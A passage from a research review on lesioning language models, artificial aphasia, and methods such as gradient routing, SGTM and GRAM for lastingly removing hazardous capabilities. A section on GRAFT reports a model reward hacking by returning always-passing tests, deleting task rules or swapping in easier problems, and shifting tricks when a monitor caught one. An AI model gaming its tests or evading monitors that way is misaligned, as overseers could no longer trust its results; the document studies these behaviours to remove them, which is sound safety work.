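Increasing the lesion from 1% to 5% of the units doubled the damage from lesioning selected units but multiplied the damage from lesioning random ones by more than seven. This is partly because the units added to the larger selected set rank lower, and most are only weakly related to the phenomenon. In addition, a model that scores 82% when intact can lose only 32 points before it reaches chance, which limits how much more damage lesioning selected units can cause than lesioning random ones.

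The damage from random ablation grows faster than the number of units removed. Suppose a model has 20 essential units. A random 0.5% of the model's units includes at least one of them about 10% of the time, a random 1% about 18%, and a random 5% about 64%.

The damage also accumulates from block to block. These researchers zeroed coordinates of the residual stream after every block, and each zero deletes whatever all earlier blocks had written there. If a random share $p$ of the coordinates goes to zero after each block, the share that survives 30 blocks untouched is $(1-p)^{30}$. That is 86% for a lesion of 0.5%, 74% for 1% and only 21% for 5%. A random 5% lesion therefore destroys most of the original contents of the stream, and it hardly matters which units one chose. (This is a calculation from the method, not a measurement.)

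A study that tests only one lesion size can make an ability look either localized or distributed, depending on the size. Experiments that lesion patches of a topographic model should use several sizes, and the small lesions will give more information about selectivity.

### Artificial aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Several groups have tried to produce these impairments in language models, which tests whether different lesions cause different kinds of failure.

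In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model, OLMo, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE replaces each MLP with 64 smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to eight of them. To find the relevant components, they fine-tuned each model on transcripts of patients with one type of aphasia and tracked which weights contributed most. They then overwrote up to 2% of the components in the original model with random weights and gave the damaged model a text version of a clinical aphasia test.

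Targeted lesions lowered the scores of both models more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions did about equal damage. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion did more damage than the Broca lesion, and the top experts for each type were linked to more distinct sets of grammatical phenomena. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts design makes language functions easier to separate.

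The design could produce that result without any specialisation for language. Each expert processes only one token in eight on average, so removing one doesn't affect most tokens, whereas the ordinary model uses its MLP units for every token. A larger drop in one overall score also doesn't show that the two lesions caused different symptoms. The evidence comes from one pair of models and only 63 transcripts of Wernicke's aphasia.

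*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, from October 2026, addresses the problem that a damaged model may simply produce garbage. It trains a classifier to recognise healthy speech, three groups of aphasia and "model scrambles", such as endless repetition, and then searches for lesions that make a model's answer look aphasic. The search covers 42 settings, which combine seven models, two tasks (telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich) and three targets.

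| What the search disabled | How it chose | Successes out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Ranked by classifier score, added one by one, then pruned | 38 |
| Attention heads | Repeated random sampling, guided by the classifier | 23 |
| Parameters | Added step by step, guided by the classifier | 25 |
| Heads or parameters | Patient transcripts instead of the classifier | 2 to 10, depending on the method |

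Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers. The authors conclude that lesioning heads works better than lesioning parameters. But the other search over heads succeeded less often than the search over parameters, so the search procedure seems to matter at least as much as the choice between heads and parameters.

Success here is also weaker evidence than it would be in a lesion study with a fixed target. The search scores one answer at a time and keeps changing the lesion until that answer looks right, and a model with hundreds of heads has an enormous number of combinations to try. This probably explains the poor transfer to other tasks described earlier. The lesions for different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably.

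*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix at a time, without searching for which weights to target, in five models with about a billion parameters. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers for symptoms. Lesions to MLPs caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers, and lesions to attention did so in 56.8%. The kinds of symptom differed a little more. MLP lesions led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, while attention lesions disproportionately affected fluency and the forms of words. These differences remained when weights were replaced with their average instead of zero.

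The overall pattern was unlike human aphasia. Repetition loops appeared in 43% of the models' answers and 11% of the patients'. In a subset that clinicians had checked, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classic aphasia syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model samples.

Lesions to early layers did the most damage, and lesions beyond about 70% of the way through the model had almost no effect. Yet Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units for subject-verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers. The two results are compatible if late units help to choose between "is" and "are", because a grammar test easily detects errors in that choice, but a count of symptoms in free text may miss them.

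The effect of damage also depended on model size. In a model with 7 billion parameters, disabling components in any single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only after damage to several layers at once, and the MLPs were again more vulnerable. Removing a quarter of the weights in one of the MLP matrices led to repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for the matrix that produces attention keys. Damaging a patch in one layer of a large topographic model might also produce no detectable symptoms, as suggested earlier for TopoLM.

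## Whether spatial layout could help remove a capability from a large model

Disabling units can remove an ability for the length of an experiment. But a developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill, such as designing a virus, needs it to stay removed even if someone with a copy of the model tries to restore it.

### What removal requires

The disabled units must be necessary for the capability but not for the model's other abilities. There must be no second copy of the capability elsewhere on the sheet or in another layer, and the capability must not return after brief retraining.

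Any working language model can learn virology from enough virology text, so "brief" needs a point of comparison. Researchers usually compare with data filtering, in which developers leave a topic out of the training text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) measured how much biology text a model needed to catch up with an ordinary model trained on Wikipedia. A model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed 92 million tokens. Another model had learned biology and then undergone RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal response to a topic. It needed only 13 million, so much of the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

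### What smoothness does for each requirement

A smoothness loss doesn't make a patch necessary for anything, because it ignores what later layers use.

Smoothness may also make it harder to remove one capability without damaging others. Smooth maps change gradually, so related topics will probably sit next to each other and share units where they meet. Removing every unit used for virology would then remove some immunology too, while removing fewer would leave some virology behind. Some overlap is unavoidable in any model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccine manufacturing, which draws on some of the same knowledge as biological weapons.

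Rewarding neighbouring units for similar activity may gather a function that would otherwise be scattered, but the loss Rathi and colleagues used for TopoLM doesn't penalise second copies of that function in other layers or in distant parts of the same sheet.

In Topo-Omni, AlKhamissi and colleagues found regions selective for visual categories in both the vision encoder and the language module. Suppressing the encoder's face units was enough to stop the model from identifying faces, so the language module's regions apparently could not compensate while they depended on the encoder for input. Retraining might still use those regions to recover the ability.

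Redundancy among neighbours also makes a capability easier to restore. Suppose that a cluster has 100 units, and each unit's activation is the sum of a shared signal and its own random noise, with equal variance. Any two units then correlate at 0.5. Averaging $n$ of them recovers this share of the signal's variance:

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

All 100 units together give 99%. If an ablation misses ten units at the cluster's edge, those ten still give 91%. A later layer that sums the cluster's activity would receive a signal one tenth as strong, so the model might seem to have lost the ability. But retraining would only have to increase the weights on the ten remaining units to restore it.

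A developer also cannot choose which units a smoothness loss clusters together. The loss clusters units that activate together on the training text, and the units involved in virology may not form a cluster of their own.

Related methods that use no labels have had mixed results. In 2025 work cited by Roland and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues trained networks with a loss that discouraged interaction between clusters of units. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised for particular tasks. According to the title of Ranka and colleagues' study of vision transformers, topographic training concentrates causal circuits but does not improve "monosemanticity", the tendency of a unit to respond to just one thing. A smaller circuit would be easier to delete, but deleting it would harm performance on any other tasks its units serve.

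### Reserving units for a topic

In ordinary training, every piece of text produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should change to improve the prediction, and all the weights learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update to the weights $\theta$ is

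$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\; m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the loss on text $x$, $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A mask value of 1 lets a weight learn from the text, and 0 prevents it. The developer can therefore decide in advance where the model will store a topic.

In a small demonstration by Cloud and colleagues on a model with 303 million parameters, the mask let the gradient pass through only one coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers when the next word was "California". After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the mask had applied only to "California". Adding a constant to the coordinate made the model write about California.

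Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved units have learned a useful feature from the routed examples, they also help predict related unlabeled text. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, which weakens its training signal for learning the same feature. Absorption is the main advantage over data filtering, which lets the model learn freely from every document the filter misses.

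The largest model had 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP units in each of eight layers, then deleted those units. The deletion initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.69). They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then retrained it on two of the biology texts for 20 steps. Afterward, the biology loss was still 0.18 above its original value, and the web loss was 0.03 above. These increases correspond to about 20% higher perplexity on hazardous biology and 3% higher on web text, a real but modest difference.

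Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and MLP units in every block and treats text in three ways:

| Training text | Reserved units while predicting | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | On | Reserved only |
| Labelled as something else | Off | All others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

Switching off the reserved units for some general text trains the rest of the model to work without them. Cloud and colleagues had masked gradients as they passed back through activations, which also distorted learning in earlier layers and let some target text change weights outside the reserved units. SGTM instead computes the whole gradient normally, then discards the part for weights that should not change.

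For the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each block for biology. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the strictly filtered model needed. At any level of general performance, it was worse at biology than either filtered model they trained. Reaching the same general performance as an ordinary model took about 5% or 6% more computation.

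SGTM's slightly weaker general performance may explain part of its resistance to retraining. When the researchers compared SGTM with filtered models stopped early to match its general loss, its later recovery resembled that of a model trained with only biology articles filtered out.

They also measured how much the rest of the network learns from target text that has no label. In a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, they hid the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved units, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Leakage, the ratio of this number to the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens, was 0.7%. For filtering, it is 100% by definition. Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

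SGTM does not stop a user from putting the missing information into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect it to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is.

### Larger models in 2026

Roland and colleagues released GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) in July 2026 and tested it on models with up to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds several small MLPs, or modules, beside the main MLP in every block, one for each restricted topic, such as virology. On virology text, the main MLP and the virology module are both active. The module learns from every batch of this text, while the rest of the network learns from only some batches (half of them in the main experiments). On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.

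The researchers measure performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. Even a model that was never trained on virology won't score 0, because much of a virology paper is ordinary English.

An 800-million-parameter GRAM model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language. With different modules switched on, it performed nearly as well as five models trained on separately filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. Roland and colleagues then tested whether the models could regain removed topics by fine-tuning them on 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, from each topic. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as data filtering did, while a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied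 after training, regained most of what it had lost.

GRAM's advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training text had no labels. Its ratio on removed topics was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly.

With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. The researchers trained a main model without the restricted topics, froze it, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each topic. Deleting an adapter removes its topic because the main model never learned that topic. With half the labels, however, this method also scored 0.85, and its performance dropped when several adapters were active together.

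*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating. Its method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, only the adapter marked for deletion learns from it. Both adapters learn from all other attempts, and the one to keep also trains alone on a separate task where cheating is impossible.

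In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return a test that checked its answer. It could cheat by returning a test that always passed, by deleting the rule against reusing numbers, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first trick. When the researchers penalised the attempts it flagged, the model switched to deleting the rule about 26% of the time. When the researchers used GRAFT and then deleted the adapter, all cheating fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

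As a control, Ward and colleagues trained the same two adapters without using the monitor, so that both learned from every attempt, and then deleted one. The model still cheated about 22% of the time. Setting aside a region and deleting it later was not enough, because without routing the behaviour had not been confined to that region.

A version of GRAFT for supervised fine-tuning worked on Qwen3-32B, the largest model in this line of work. The researchers trained it on coding examples that included cheating, and the finished model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it. But GRAFT only removes behaviors that a model learns during the new training. The original model stays frozen, so anything dangerous it learned in pretraining remains.

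### Experts modelled on brain networks

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) combined labels with a design taken from neuroscience. Its model, MiCRo, comes from the same EPFL laboratory as TopoLM and Topo-Omni but has no sheet. MiCRo has four copies of every block of a pretrained model, which serve as experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A small router sends each token to one expert in each layer.

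Training has three stages. The experts first learn from 3,055 examples in which GPT-4o has assigned each phrase to an expert. The router then uses the same examples to learn to choose experts. Finally, the whole model trains on 939,000 ordinary instruction-following examples without expert labels. The experts largely keep their specialties through this last stage, so a small labelled set can have a lasting effect.

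Removing the logic expert substantially lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Other effects were less selective. Scores on social-reasoning tasks also fell when the researchers removed the world expert, and removing the language expert reduced scores on most benchmarks to about chance. The 2025 tests used models built from base models with about 1 billion parameters. For ICLR, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) added a 3-billion-parameter model, which gave similar results for mathematics.

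MiCRo is probably a poor fit for removing a capability. All four experts start as copies of the same pretrained block, so each begins with the original model's mathematical knowledge. Training makes the experts different, but nothing in it erases that knowledge from the three that don't specialize in mathematics. If the mathematics expert were removed, brief retraining might therefore restore the skill. The 2025 paper reports no retraining test.

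Mixture-of-experts models that develop their own division of labour may be less modular than they look. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) describes a test on Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. The researchers grouped experts by the inputs the model sent to them, registered this grouping in advance, and then disabled experts to see whether the expected abilities suffered. The apparent modularity mostly disappeared, and even in a model this large, the researchers could predict little about what would fail without certain experts from knowing which topics those experts responded to.

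### Arguments for a spatial layout

| Method | Largest model | Labels needed | Evidence on lasting removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | 0.7B | A list of 20 tokens | Modest loss remained after retraining |
| SGTM | 254M | Topics of articles | Relearning as slow as with strict filtering |
| GRAM | 5B | Topics of documents; half can be missing | Recovery close to filtering |
| GRAFT | 32B | Flags from an incomplete monitor | Concerns new habits, not existing knowledge |
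| MiCRo | 3B | 3,055 labelled examples | No retraining test |
| Spatial loss | 3B (adapted) | None during training | No removal test for language |

All the other methods in the table need some labels before training, and good labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. Using it would discard more than 8% of the training text. Developers may also not foresee which capability will be dangerous. GRAM has no module to delete for a topic that nobody labelled, whereas a spatial loss organises the whole sheet without a list of topics.

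The developer would still need labelled examples to run a virology localizer after training, but a few hundred might be enough, and the developer could write them once the danger became known.

A map could also help people inspect what they're about to delete. They could see whether a proposed cut covers a whole cluster, look for a second cluster elsewhere, and check which functions lie along the edge. If a virology localizer selected 40 of the 49 units in a patch, the other nine would be worth examining, since a localizer with few examples will miss some relevant units.

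### Arguments against

A programmer can disable scattered units as easily as adjacent ones. In an ordinary model, software could also find the nine missed units by looking for units whose activations correlate with those of the other 40. A sheet lets people see such correlations at a glance, but software could compute the same information without it.

A more serious objection is that deleting a cluster of units would leave a network that had already trained on the topic. In SGTM, labelled biology text never changes the weights that remain after deletion, whereas in TopoLM every weight can learn from every document. The spatial loss may gather the units that respond to virology in one place, but it doesn't stop units elsewhere from learning virology as well.

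Finding the right units after training has also proved difficult in ordinary models. Cloud and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lo and colleagues, who found that models can quickly relearn a concept after researchers prune the neurons responsible for it. Cloud and colleagues suggest this may be because it's hard to identify exactly which parts of a network a task uses. A developer who looked for a cluster on TopoLM's sheet would face the same problem. The layout would make relevant units easier to find, but the cluster might not include everything the task used.

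Spatial layout would help remove a capability only if disabling a patch in a spatially trained model confined the damage to that capability better than disabling the best patch in an ordinary model whose units had been rearranged by similarity. Otherwise, the developer could rearrange an ordinary model and skip spatial training.

### The gap in scale

Command A+ is roughly 1,700 times the size of TopoLM and 70 times the size of Topo-Omni, the largest topographic language model so far.

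The most important question is whether spatial layout could help remove a dangerous capability, and researchers can't use small models to answer it because those models lack such capabilities. Shilov and colleagues could not get meaningful results from a standard test of hazardous knowledge with their 254-million-parameter model, which is twice the size of TopoLM, so they measured prediction loss on biology articles instead. Researchers could still use a small topographic model to test whether grammar or a topic is localized.

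For methods that use labels, there is some evidence of how results change with model size. GRAM performed similarly to data filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both suppressed the removed topics more effectively as models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning English, which general text also teaches, while a larger model learns more that is specific to virology and can therefore be removed. However, they trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above, and GRAM's score on the topic it was supposed to keep was an outlier at 5 billion.

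The retraining test also became easier to pass as the models grew, because larger models were trained on more text but retrained on the same half-million tokens. Each restricted topic made up about 0.25% of the training text. By a rough calculation, that was about 2.5 million tokens per topic for the 50-million-parameter model and 250 million for the 5-billion-parameter model. The retraining text was therefore equal to 20% of the original topic text for the smallest model, but only 0.2% for the largest. The comparison with filtering is still fair because every method was retrained on the same number of tokens, but the decline in recovery with model size is weak evidence that large models resist a determined attacker.

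No comparable series of models exists for a spatial loss. To show that layout is a plausible route to removal, researchers would need evidence that three conditions hold as models grow. Patches must keep their advantage over patches in a rearranged ordinary model. The number of separate clusters serving one capability must stay small, even though larger models have more layers that can hold copies. After deletion, relearning must be about as slow as in a filtered model of the same size, with a retraining budget that grows with the training text.

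Adapting a pretrained model, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did with Topo-Omni, takes the least compute of the ways to build a larger topographic model. It is also the least promising for lasting removal, because the model has learned its capabilities before the spatial loss is applied. Zeroing a patch of Topo-Omni deletes a subspace of the residual stream but leaves the weights that implement the capability in place. Retraining could adjust those weights to use the remaining directions.

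### Routing text to a patch of the sheet

A developer could combine the two approaches by reserving a patch of the sheet, routing labelled virology text to it, and applying a spatial loss to the whole sheet. No published study appears to have tried this.

The routing would determine which knowledge is concentrated and where, which a spatial loss can't do. The spatial loss might help with unlabelled virology text. Some of what the model learns from that text will end up in units outside the reserved patch, and if those units respond to the same documents as the units inside, the loss would favour placing them nearby. Removing a slightly larger area could then remove that knowledge too.

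The spatial loss could also undermine the routing. TopoLoss pulls each unit's incoming weights towards those of its neighbours, so units just outside the patch could acquire virology-detecting weights even though the mask kept virology text from updating them. Computing the loss separately inside and outside the patch would prevent this, but it would also stop stray virology features from gathering at the patch's edge.

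Another option is to delete a margin around the patch as well. On the 48-by-64 sheet of a GPT-Neo TopoNet, an 8-by-8 patch has 64 units, the number of MLP units that SGTM reserved in each block. TopoLoss mostly evens out differences over about three units, so a margin three units wide would be a sensible start. The deletion would then cover 14 by 14 units, or 196, and remove 6% of the layer instead of 2%.

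Testing the idea would require three versions of the same model, with the same labels and the same number of deleted units. One would use routing alone. The other two would add the spatial loss, one with the reserved units side by side and the other with them scattered across the sheet. Researchers would hide half of the virology labels, delete the reserved units and their margins, and retrain all three versions on the same virology text. If the version with adjacent units relearned virology more slowly than both of the others, with the same general performance, adjacency would have contributed to removal.
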